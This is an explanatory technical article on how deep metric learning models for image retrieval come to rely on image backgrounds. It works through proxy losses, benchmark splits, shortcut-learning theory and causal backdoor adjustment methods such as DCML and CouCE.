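# Background shortcuts in deep metric learning and the use of causal adjustment against them

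## Embedding models, class proxies and tests on unseen classes

Deep metric learning trains a neural network to measure how similar two images are. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the network so that images of the same kind of thing have embeddings close together and images of different things have embeddings far apart. Image search, face recognition and the re-identification of people across cameras all use such networks. These networks can mistakenly compare backgrounds instead of the objects in front of them, for example by judging two birds similar because both were photographed at ponds. Some researchers have tried to fix this with tools from causal inference.

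An image classifier ends in a layer with one output per class, so a classifier trained on 100 bird species can only answer with one of those 100. A retrieval system instead embeds every image in a database and stores the vectors, then embeds the user's query photo and returns the images whose vectors are nearest. This procedure does not use a list of classes, so it also runs on species, cars or products that were absent from training. Systems commonly scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters. Closeness is then the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

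### From pairs and triplets to proxies

A loss is the number that training tries to make small, and the older losses in this field compare images directly with each other. The contrastive loss, from 2006, takes a pair of images from the same class at distance $d_p$ and a pair from different classes at distance $d_n$:

$$[d_p - m_{pos}]_+ + [m_{neg} - d_n]_+$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ set negative values to zero, so a same-class pair adds nothing to the loss once its distance is below the threshold $m_{pos}$, and a different-class pair adds nothing once its distance is above $m_{neg}$. The triplet loss compares two distances instead of using fixed thresholds. For an anchor image, a positive from the same class and a negative from another, the loss is $[d_{ap} - d_{an} + m]_+$, which is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $m$. This allows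 some classes to be more spread out than others.

Both involve too many combinations to cover in training. A training set of $n$ images contains on the order of $n^2$ pairs and $n^3$ triplets, while each training step uses only a small batch. *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (Movshovitz-Attias, Toshev and colleagues, 2017) puts the ratio of training set size to batch size in the tens of thousands. The number of steps needed to cover every triplet grows with the cube of that ratio, so it is at least a trillion. Practitioners instead search for informative triplets, but this creates other problems. For instance, picking only the hardest triplets gives noisy gradients and can leave training stuck in a poor solution.

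Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues avoided this by giving each class a proxy, a learned vector in the embedding space that represents the whole class. Training then compares each image only with the proxies. They justify this with the triangle inequality. If every image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its proxy, then replacing the positive and negative images with their proxies changes the difference between their distances to the anchor by at most $2\epsilon$. If the difference measured with the proxies exceeds $2\epsilon$, the real images therefore have the same ordering. The proxies are trained together with the network and discarded afterward, since retrieval uses only the embeddings.

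The proxy loss that matters most here comes from face recognition, where Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, introduced it. Deng and Zhang (2022), in *Deep Causal Metric Learning*, built their causal method, DCML, on top of it. For one image it reads:

$$K(h_i, y_i, c) = -\log \frac{e^{a(\cos(h_i, c_{y_i}) - m)}}{e^{a(\cos(h_i, c_{y_i}) - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y_i} e^{a \cos(h_i, c_j)}}$$

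Here $h_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its class, and $c$ is the set of all proxies, where $c_{y_i}$ is the proxy of the image's own class and $c_j$ is the proxy of another class $j$. The function $\cos$ is cosine similarity, $a$ is a fixed scale, and $m$ is the margin. The training loss sums this over all images.

The fraction is the correct proxy's share, between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when this share is close to 1. With two classes, a scale of 10 and an image whose cosine is 0.8 to its own proxy and 0.3 to the other, the loss without a margin is about 0.007. A margin of 0.1 lowers the first cosine to 0.7 in the calculation and raises the loss to about 0.018. The image was already closer to its own proxy, but with the margin, training keeps moving it closer.

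The scale is needed because cosines cannot exceed 1. With 100 classes, a scale of 1 and no margin, the right class could not get a share above about 7%, however good the embedding. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound for the scale, which is about 6.7 for the centre of each of 100 classes to get a share of 90%. The formula does not depend on which part of the picture produced $h_i$, so background that correlates with a class can lower the loss just as the object can.

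Other proxy losses are variations on this. Proxy-NCA, the 2017 original, uses distances instead of cosines, has no margin, and sums only over the wrong proxies in the denominator. Proxy-Anchor, from *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2020), compares each proxy with all images in the batch, rather than each image with the proxies. How strongly it pulls an image toward a proxy or pushes it away depends on how hard that image is relative to the others. *Smooth Proxy-Anchor Loss for Noisy Metric Learning* (2020) describes the aim as pulling in the most dissimilar image of the right class and pushing away the most similar image of a wrong one.

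*SoftTriple Loss* (2019) gives each class several proxies, so that images of a class with varied appearances don't all have to cluster around one point. According to *The Group Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2019), SoftTriple uses ten proxies per class, and its accuracy drops by 3 percentage points with only one.

### Three datasets, split by class

Nearly all of the evidence comes from three public datasets. In each of them, every test image belongs to a class that does not appear in the training set.

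| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training / test classes | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 100 / 100 | birds in their natural surroundings |
| Cars-196 | 16,185 | 196 car models | 98 / 98 | cars in varied places, light and angles |
| Stanford Online Products (SOP) | 120,053 | 22,634 products | 11,318 / 11,316 | photos from eBay listings |

The standard split for birds and cars is alphabetical, with the first half of the class names used for training and the second half for testing. SOP comes with its own split and has far fewer images per class, around five against roughly 59 for the birds and 83 for the cars. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, point out that a class in SOP consists of all the images from one product page, often taken in the same setting.

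The usual score is Recall@1 (also written R@1 or P@1), the share of queries whose nearest neighbour has the right class. It depends only on the first result. Two other measures, R-precision and MAP@R, use the first $R$ results, where $R$ is the number of correct images available for the query. R-precision is the share of these results that are correct. MAP@R also takes their order into account. Each position with a correct result gets the precision up to that point, each position with a wrong result gets zero, and the score is the average over all $R$ positions.

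Suppose a query has three correct images in the database, so $R = 3$, and the first three results are right, wrong, right. Recall@1 is 1 and R-precision is 2/3, or 0.67. For MAP@R, the three positions contribute 1, 0 and 2/3, which average 0.56. If the order were wrong, right, right, R-precision would stay at 0.67, but MAP@R would fall to 0.39 and Recall@1 to 0. None of the three metrics depends on why a neighbour is near, so a correct bird image retrieved because its reeds match those in the query still counts in full.

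### How much the losses differ

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) disputes the large gains reported in the literature, where many papers claimed relative improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss and close to 50% on the triplet loss. It points out that papers compared methods on different network architectures, which alone makes a large difference. Before any metric learning, an off-the-shelf GoogleNet reaches a Recall@1 of 41.1% on the birds and a ResNet-50 reaches 48.7%. Most papers also had no validation set and chose their settings by looking at test accuracy. The weak scores for the old losses seem to come partly from a 2016 implementation that later papers kept citing, which used only a tiny fraction of the pairs and triplets in each batch.

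Their own comparison keeps nearly everything the same across losses. For each loss, they train a BN-Inception network pretrained on ImageNet, with 128-dimensional embeddings. They split the training half of the classes into four parts and train four networks, each validated on a different part and trained on the other three. They run 50 rounds of automated search per loss, choose the settings with the best average validation score, and use ten runs with those settings to compute confidence intervals.

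The study then scores the test classes in two ways. It averages the accuracy of the four separate networks, and it also joins their four 128-dimensional embeddings into one 512-dimensional vector, in effect an ensemble. Joining the embeddings raises CosFace's Recall@1 on the birds from 59.6% to 67.3%, so anyone comparing papers has to check which score each one reports.

These are some of the MAP@R results, in percent, for the joined embeddings:

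| Loss (year) | CUB-200-2011 | Cars-196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 14.2 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 26.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| Triplet (2006) | 23.7 | 23.0 | 43.4 |
| Proxy-NCA (2017) | 24.2 | 25.4 | 47.2 |
| CosFace (2018) | 26.7 | 27.6 | 46.9 |
| SoftTriple (2019) | 26.5 | 27.1 | 47.4 |

On the birds, the losses introduced over thirteen years perform essentially no better than a well-implemented contrastive loss. On cars and products, the better proxy losses lead by two or three points, well outside the confidence intervals, though this is nowhere near a doubling. Musgrave and colleagues also conclude that if a method's performance gain turns out not to exist, the explanation of the gain must be wrong too, however attractive the theory.

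The protocol became common in work on backgrounds. Deng and Zhang adopted its training settings and measures for DCML, and Kobs and Hotho mostly followed it. The datasets have barely changed since. Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still test *CouCE*, a causal method that works with any proxy loss, on the same three.

### New classes are not necessarily new scenes

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and it fails when conditions change. The link between such a cue and the label is a spurious correlation. Kobs and Hotho give an example from earlier work on classifiers, in which networks that should recognise ships often attend to the water and then fail to identify a ship on land. A test set that shows ships only on water would not reveal this failure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual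 Recognition* that spurious correlations help prediction when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, but harm it when the distributions differ.

A test on unseen classes may well fail to expose shortcuts, because the new classes can appear against familiar backgrounds. Suppose the training classes include gulls, mostly over water, and orioles, mostly among leaves, and the test classes include terns and warblers, photographed in the same kinds of scenes. A network that separates water from leaves will still separate terns from warblers fairly well. It would lose that advantage only if the new birds also appeared in new surroundings.

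The problem is arguably worse for SOP. If photos of one product tend to share a tabletop or backdrop, matching images by background also works for products that were not in the training set. Consistent with this, Kobs and Hotho found the heaviest reliance on background in this dataset.

Milbich, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, asked how far the standard test sets are from the training sets. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs two sets of images through a pretrained network and compares the mean and covariance of the resulting features:

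$$d = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the two sets, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their covariance matrices, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The standard splits score 52.6 for the birds, 8.6 for the cars and 3.4 for SOP. Random splits in which training and test images share classes score 4.9 for the birds and 2.3 for the cars. So by this measure, two of the three standard tests of generalisation to unseen classes, the cars and SOP, involve hardly any shift.

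Milbich and colleagues then built harder splits. They swapped training classes whose average features were closer to the test set than to the rest of the training set with test classes that were closer to the training set than to the rest of the test set. When swaps no longer moved the two sets further apart, they removed the classes nearest to the other set, keeping at least half of the data. This gave nine increasingly difficult splits for the birds, with FID from 19.2 to 173.9 (two of them easier than the standard split), eight for the cars, up to 123.0, and eight for SOP, up to 235.1.

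For every method tested, accuracy falls steadily as the splits get harder. S2SD, which trains the network partly on its own outputs, is the best method overall, but its Recall@1 on the cars still drops from 87.9% to 72.6%. Larger networks start a little higher but fall just as much. On SOP, two proxy losses, Proxy-Anchor and ArcFace (a close relative of CosFace with the margin on the angle), degrade more than the other methods on the hard splits. The gap is modest, but it would not have shown up on the standard split. Averaged over all eight splits, the two losses score 74.0 and 73.9, against 75.1 for S2SD.

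Milbich and colleagues move whole classes to avoid biasing the splits by image context unrelated to the object categories. Each class includes both its objects and their usual surroundings, and FID responds to both. When accuracy drops between an easy split and a hard one, the cause may be the unfamiliar birds or the unfamiliar places. The score alone cannot separate them, so these splits are not a test of background reliance.

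## Why a proxy loss rewards background that occurs with the class

The gradient of the CosFace loss shows how the embedding comes to encode background during training. The gradient is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and each training step moves the network's weights slightly in the opposite direction.

### The gradient of the loss

Let $p_j$ be the share of proxy $j$ in the loss formula, after subtracting the margin from the right proxy's cosine. The shares add up to 1. If embeddings and proxies all have length one, cosines are dot products, and the gradient for one image is

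$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial h_i} = a\Big(\sum_j p_j c_j - c_{y_i}\Big) = a \sum_{j \neq y_i} p_j\,(c_j - c_{y_i})$$

*Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) derives the first form for classifiers in general, and the second follows because the shares add up to 1. A training step goes against the gradient, so it moves the embedding toward its own proxy and away from the wrong ones. Wrong proxies with larger shares push the embedding harder. Scaling the embedding back to length one cancels any movement along the embedding itself and leaves only the change of direction.

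In the earlier case of two classes, with a scale of 10 and cosines of 0.8 and 0.3, the wrong proxy's share is 0.0067, so the factor $a p_j$ in front of the push is 0.067. A margin of 0.1 raises this factor to 0.18, which increases the pressure to find more evidence for the class.

To see where that evidence can come from, suppose the last layer builds the embedding as a weighted sum of features. One feature $\phi_k$ might respond to hooked beaks and another to ripples on water. Let $v_k$ be the vector that feature $k$ adds to the embedding. With two classes A and B, and leaving aside the scaling to length one, a training step changes this vector by

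$$\Delta v_k = \eta\, a\,(c_A - c_B)\Big(\sum_{i \in A} q_i\,\phi_k(x_i) - \sum_{i \in B} q_i\,\phi_k(x_i)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $x_i$ is image $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the wrong proxy for that image. The large bracket compares how strongly the feature responds to the two classes. If ripples show up more in photos of A, the bracket is positive, and from then on ripples move an embedding toward A's proxy. The same happens for hooked beaks if A has them and B doesn't. The formula contains nothing about which part of the image a feature came from, so any feature that separates the training classes gets a push.

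### Two cues, one from the object and one from the scene

In a hypothetical example, two classes, A and B, are equally common. An object cue points to the right class in 90% of images and a background cue in 95%, and the two cues err independently within each class. Each cue is coded +1 when it points to A and −1 when it points to B.

An object cue of +1 makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of A, and a background cue of +1 makes them 19 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add:

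$$\text{score} = \ln 9 \times \text{object} + \ln 19 \times \text{background} = 2.20 \times \text{object} + 2.94 \times \text{background}$$

Without a margin, the average softmax loss is lowest when the score that separates the two classes equals these log-odds. The lowest average loss is 0.119 with both cues, 0.199 with the background alone, and 0.325 with the object alone. A network that ignored the background would therefore have nearly three times the loss of one that used both cues.

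When the cues disagree, the prediction always follows the background, because its 2.94 is larger than the object's 2.20. Accuracy is therefore 95%, the same as with the background alone. If the backgrounds became random, accuracy would drop to 50%, although the object cue alone would still give 90%.

Images with a misleading background work against this. At the best score, an image with the right object cue but the wrong background has a wrong-proxy share of 0.68, against 0.006 when both cues are right, so it contributes more than a hundred times as much to the gradient. But only 5% of the images have a misleading background, so the opposing gradients balance at a background weight of 2.94 rather than at zero.

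### From tigers and dogs to wolves and lions

Deng and Zhang illustrate the problem with a training set of tigers, mostly in forests, and Alaskan dogs, mostly in snow. The test classes are wolves and lions, and the query is a wolf in a forest. They argue that the network will wrongly place this wolf closer to a lion in a forest than to wolves in snow.

We can quantify this with the two-cue score. We assume that the new animals still vary along the learned object cue, with lions on the tigers' side and wolves on the dogs' side, and that each weighted cue has its own coordinate in the embedding. The distances below use the unrounded weights.

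| Image | Object coordinate | Background coordinate | Distance from the wolf in a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another wolf in a forest | −2.20 | 2.94 | 0 |
| Lion in a forest | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.39 |
| Wolf in snow | −2.20 | −2.94 | 5.89 |
| Lion in snow | 2.20 | −2.94 | 7.35 |

The lion in a forest is closer than the wolf in snow, as Deng and Zhang predicted. All these vectors have the same length, so ranking by cosine similarity would give the same order.

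Recall@1 can be perfect despite this error. Suppose the query is a wolf in a forest, and the database holds another wolf in a forest, two wolves in snow and two lions in forests. The nearest image is the other forest wolf, so Recall@1 is 1. The next two are lions, which lowers both R-precision and MAP@R to 0.33. Without the background coordinate, the three wolves would come first and all three scores would be 1.

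The example assumes that the object cue also separates wolves from lions. If the network had instead learned to tell tigers from dogs by their stripes, the object coordinate would be the same for wolves and lions, since neither has stripes, and a wolf in a forest would lie at distance 0 from a lion in a forest. The background coordinate would still work as before, because snow looks the same whichever animal stands in it.

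This is why it matters that metric learning is tested on new classes. An ordinary classifier is tested on the same classes it was trained on, so what it learned about the objects still applies. In metric learning, the object cue may transfer badly while the scene cue transfers intact. *Sharing Matters for Generalization in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) does not discuss backgrounds, but it argues that features that separate the training classes describe those classes so closely that they are unlikely to suit new ones. It proposes that models also learn features that several classes share. *Energy Confused Adversarial Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Image Retrieval and Clustering* (2019) argues that a feature too weak to separate the training classes might still help with new ones. In the stripes example, a feature for manes would have been valuable in the test even though it was useless in training.

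A scene cue can also help if it still goes with the class when the classes are new, as with the terns and warblers earlier. If wolves always appeared in forests and lions always in snow, the background would widen the gap between the species from 4.39 to 7.35 and retrieval would improve. The cue does harm when the new classes share scenes or move between them. Water doesn't help distinguish two species of seabird that both live over it, and a photo of either one on land ends up far from the rest of its class.

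Whether the link between background and class holds depends on the application. For a database of wild birds, it may hold most of the time. For product search, Kobs and Hotho point out that the user's photo usually has a different background from the images in the database, so relying on background should hurt retrieval.

### Similarity depends on the task

Yuan and colleagues say that standard objectives capture "what co-occurs" and not "what causes similarity". The gradient supports the first half of this claim, because it pushes the model to use a feature that occurs more with one label than with another, whatever the reason for the difference.

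The second half is harder to accept as it stands, because whether two images are similar depends on the task. Relying on background is therefore an error only for some tasks. Deng and Zhang acknowledge this with an example of two pictures of tigers in forests. The task could be to compare the tigers or to compare the forests, and that choice determines which is the object and which is the background. For someone searching for pictures of forests, the tiger would be the shortcut.

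If every tiger in the training set is in a forest and every dog is in snow, the images and their grouping are the same whether the classes are named "tiger" and "dog" or "forest" and "snow". Whatever the loss, these data alone cannot determine which task the user intended. A few tigers in snow would help, since their labels show that the animal decides the class, but the two-cue example shows that a few may not be enough.

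The causal claim is better understood as a claim about changes to the image. Replacing the forest behind a tiger with snow would not change the right answer for an animal search. A method needs a source for this information about the goal, such as object masks, edited images or an assumption about which features stay stable. Both causal methods start from a causal graph in which background influences both the image and the learned metric, and the assumption that background should be discounted is built into that graph.

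### Whether proxies are specially to blame

Pair and triplet losses use the same class labels as proxy losses. If water appears behind gulls but not orioles, encoding water brings two gulls closer and pushes a gull and an oriole apart, which also lowers a contrastive loss. Deng and Zhang say that both kinds of loss absorb background differences.

Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, give a mathematical reason to expect similar behaviour. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For embeddings $Z$ and labels $Y$, it can take two equivalent forms:

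$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty or spread. The first form is large when the embedding identifies the label, which is the aim of a classification loss. The second is large when embeddings spread out overall but cluster tightly within each class, which is the aim of a pair loss. Boudiaf and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy, the softmax loss without the margin or the scaling to length one, amounts to maximising this quantity. They also show that cross-entropy is an upper bound on a particular pair loss, and link four established losses, including the contrastive loss, to the second form.

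In the two-cue example, the object cue carries 0.53 bits of information about the class, the background cue 0.71 bits, and both together 0.83. An objective that maximises mutual information therefore rewards using the background, whether it works with proxies or pairs. The links to the pair losses involve approximations, so they don't show that every loss produces the same embedding.

The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Kobs and Hotho found ranking losses (which compare images with each other) and classification losses about equally vulnerable to background changes. But Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022) compared 14 pretrained models in *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* and found that models with similar accuracy can learn different features. They correlated maps of the image regions each model relied on, and used computer-generated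 cars to test properties such as colour and lighting one at a time. The clearest differences were between classification and ranking losses, so the choice of loss does affect what a network learns, even if it makes little difference to how much the network relies on background overall.

*Learning to Generate Novel Classes for Deep Metric Learning* (2022) shows retrieval examples in which Proxy-Anchor returns mostly images of the wrong class whose backgrounds match the query's. Training with synthetic classes corrects these results. The paper uses the examples to show the benefit of its own method, and they include no pair loss for comparison, so they are weak evidence against proxies in particular.

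Some of the reliance on background may come from before metric learning starts, since the networks usually begin with weights pretrained on whole images. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that when retrieval systems average a pretrained network's features over the object's region only, the resulting descriptors still carry information about the context. If so, masking out the background at the last step doesn't remove that information, and neither would replacing the proxy loss with a pair loss.

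### The preference for simple cues

The two-cue example assumed that the object cue is wrong in 10% of images. In a bird dataset, however, the bird's species determines the label, so the background adds no information once the species is known. A network that recognised every bird perfectly would gain nothing from the background. If co-occurrence were the whole explanation, enough training should make the network stop using the pond.

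Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that even a linear model can rely on a shortcut when another input gives the label exactly. Each of their artificial examples has 300 inputs. One is the label itself, coded +1 or −1. Another is a shortcut that is ten times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. The other 298 are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing.

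When several solutions fit the data perfectly, a linear model trained in this way converges toward the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. Since the shortcut is ten times as large as the label, a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the score as a weight of 1 on the label. The shortcut is wrong for 10% of examples, which the model classifies correctly by memorising their noise. The model learns the shortcut because using it and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights overall than relying on the label.

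Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once the margin passes a threshold, which encourages equal margins on all examples. They prove that in their linear setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a model with exactly equal margins uses only the true label. It's unclear how much of this applies to CosFace, where scaling to length one already limits the size of the margins.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper measures bias as a network's reliance on the more available cue compared with that of a statistically optimal classifier. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce bias, and deeper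 networks were more biased. When the difference in availability was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive cue than on the more predictive one.

By contrast, the linear model that Puli and colleagues studied relied heavily on the shortcut. The two results probably reflect different mechanisms, since their data included hundreds of noise inputs that the model could use to memorise exceptions, while the data of Hermann and colleagues contained only the two cues. A deep network trained on a few thousand photographs could be subject to both mechanisms.

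The most relevant kind of availability for backgrounds is size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and it favoured the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less reliable. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds in which the background often matches the type of bird. As they made the background more predictive, the network made more errors on birds with mismatched backgrounds, and many more than an optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on those birds. This is good evidence that classifiers use backgrounds more than is statistically justified, though the experiments didn't directly test retrieval on new classes.

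Several other studies call this tendency a simplicity bias, meaning that neural networks favor simple rules over complex ones. In an extreme case from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the 249 complex features did not change the network's performance, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) suggests that networks are more likely to learn a simple cue because far more settings of their weights correspond to simple cues than to complex ones.

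Later work suggests that the bias is not fixed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which indicated the class. Networks with the standard ReLU activation function relied mostly on the digits, but changing the function shifted the preference toward either the digits or the photographs. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that image classifiers relied strongly on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks. A watermark seems about as simple as a cue can be, but the ones in this study varied in font, size and position, so availability explains the result better than simplicity alone.

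Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of training data to the explanation. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, where the description includes the rule that predicts them. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the length to minimise is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. With few examples, the first term dominates and a simple background rule wins. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rule for recognising the bird takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule for recognising water, but saves 0.1 bits per image. The bird rule then becomes the shorter description after 10,000 images.

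More data doesn't always make the network rely on the object, however. Complex background details can reveal where an image was taken, and combining them with the object may predict the training labels better than the object alone. With enough data, the better predictions outweigh the added complexity of the rule, which may then fail in new places. The theory therefore predicts that the network relies on the object within a range of dataset sizes, on simple shortcuts below that range, and on complex environmental cues above it. In experiments with handwritten digits, where colour was the simple shortcut and watermarks were the complex cue, the networks switched between features in the predicted order. Marty and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is not known where standard metric-learning datasets fall relative to that range.

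## Background as a confounder and the adjustment formula

Deng and Zhang, and Yuan and colleagues, treat the link between animals and their surroundings in a training set as a case of confounding. A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its effect. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives the example of farmers who fumigate their soil against eelworms to increase their oat harvest. Last year's eelworm population affects both which plots the farmers choose to treat and how many worms there are this year, and this year's worms affect the harvest. Comparing treated with untreated plots therefore mixes the effect of the fumigant with the effect of the worms, however many plots the data cover.

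### Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

Pearl represents such a situation as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. An equation computes each variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a random disturbance. Leaving out an arrow also means assuming that one variable does not directly influence another.

The notation $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to the value $x$ from outside, as an experimenter would. This replaces the equation that normally determines $X$ with $X = x$. In the graph, it removes the arrows into $X$ but keeps those out of it. For example, if a researcher drew lots to decide which plots to fumigate, last year's worms would no longer influence the treatment, but the treatment would still influence the harvest.

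Without an experiment, the distortion comes from backdoor paths, routes from $X$ to the outcome that start with an arrow into $X$. For the farmers, one such path runs from the treatment back to last year's worms and on to the harvest. Under the backdoor criterion, adjusting for a set of variables removes the distortion if the set contains nothing that $X$ influences, directly or indirectly, and blocks every backdoor path. Comparing only cases with the same value of a variable on a path usually blocks that path. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point into. It blocks the path without any adjustment, and comparing cases with the same value of it opens the path.

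If a variable $B$ with values $b$ meets the criterion, then for an outcome $M$

$$P(M \mid do(X)) = \sum_b P(M \mid X, b)\,P(b)$$

This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary probability of $M$ given $X$ looks almost the same:

$$P(M \mid X) = \sum_b P(M \mid X, b)\,P(b \mid X)$$

The ordinary and adjusted probabilities differ only in how they weight each background. The ordinary probability weights it by how often it occurs together with $X$, and the adjusted probability by how often it occurs overall.

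Suppose that half of the images in a collection show tigers and half show lions, each in a forest or in a zoo. An image counts as similar to a reference photo of a tiger if the distance between their embeddings is below some threshold. A tiger in a forest passes this test with probability 0.9 and a tiger in a zoo with probability 0.4. Of the tigers, 90% are in forests, but of all images only 50% are. Then the two values for tigers are

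$$\text{observed: } 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$$
$$\text{adjusted: } 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

The difference of 0.20 arises because tiger pictures show forests more often than pictures in general do. If the photographers had taken half of the tiger pictures in forests and half in zoos, the observed value would also have been 0.65.

Data alone cannot determine whether to adjust for a variable. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that no purely statistical definition of a confounder can work. A variable on the causal path from $X$ to the outcome correlates with both, as a confounder does, but is not a confounder. Every adjustment therefore rests on causal assumptions, which for backgrounds are the arrows in the graph. Observational data cannot test these assumptions, and adding more images does not make an error in them matter less.

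### Earlier uses in computer vision

Several papers on image recognition applied the formula to context before it was used in metric learning. In *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) aimed to find the pixels belonging to each object using training labels that list only which objects an image contains. If most pictures of horses also show a rider, a classifier trained on such labels has trouble separating the horse's pixels from the rider's.

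In Zhang and colleagues' causal graph, a "context prior", meaning the usual arrangement of objects in a scene, influences both the image and a representation of the image in terms of typical contexts. The image and this representation both influence the labels, so a backdoor path runs from the image through the prior and the representation to the labels. The ideal remedy would be to photograph every object in every context. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues treat the average outline of each class as one context and weight all contexts equally. On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 64.3% to 66.1%.

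*Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a graph of the same shape for classifiers that learn new classes from one or five examples each. The confounder is the knowledge in the pretrained network. If the few example dogs mostly stand on yellow grass, the classifier may mistake a lion on yellow grass for a dog. The method divides the pretrained knowledge into pieces, such as groups of feature dimensions or the classes used in pretraining, and averages over the pieces with equal weights. Adding this step to plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.58 percentage points with one example per class and 1.15 points with five. *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (2021) applied the adjustment formula to locating objects, again with one context per class.

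Running a network once for every context is slow, so all three papers use an approximation that averages the contexts inside the network and then runs it once. CouCE later adopted the same approximation. It can change the result noticeably. In the tiger example, averaging the log-odds of 0.9 and 0.4 and converting back gives a probability of 0.71, while the adjustment formula gives 0.65.

Wang and colleagues, whose causal attention method also targets classifiers, draw a simpler graph in which context directly influences the image and the label. They show that training across splits of the data, one per context, is equivalent to backdoor adjustment. Within a split that contains only pictures on grass, the grass can't help distinguish the classes.

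They also describe two difficulties with this. A class may never appear in some context (fish in the sky, for instance), and the formula then includes a probability that cannot be estimated from the data. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every combination occurs. On the animal images from NICO, a dataset of objects with labelled contexts, accuracy stayed fairly stable with two to four splits but dropped sharply with one split for every context.

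Merging contexts into larger splits avoids the missing combinations but can remove useful evidence. In one example from Wang and colleagues, all the birds in the sky had their wings spread, so the split containing the sky also represented spread wings. Training then suppressed the wings along with the sky, a problem they call over-adjustment.

The later paper *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) also treats pretraining data as a confounder, but rejects the backdoor adjustment formula because pretraining datasets are often too large to access and divide into groups.

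### The graphs behind DCML and CouCE

In DCML, Deng and Zhang adopt the graph with a context prior and replace the label with a distance metric. $D$ is the context prior, $X$ the image, $S$ the spurious representation and $M$ the metric. In CouCE, Yuan and colleagues use almost the same graph, with different letters and one more variable. Here $B$ is the background environment, $F$ the foreground nuisance, $Z$ the spurious feature and $M$ the embedding used to compute distances.

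| Arrow in DCML | Arrow in CouCE | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $D \to X$ | $B \to X$ | The dataset's context prior affects which surroundings appear with an object |
| none | $F \to X$ | Pose, viewpoint, lighting and occlusion change the image |
| $D \to S$ | $B \to Z$ | The prior affects which context features the network extracts |
| $X \to S$ | $X \to Z$ | The network extracts those features from the image |
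| $X \to M$ | $X \to M$ | The image determines the metric, which is the wanted effect |
| $S \to M$ | $Z \to M$ | The context features also enter the metric |

Yuan and colleagues do not list $X \to Z$ among their paths, but they define $Z$ as something the encoder extracts, and the encoder's input is the image.

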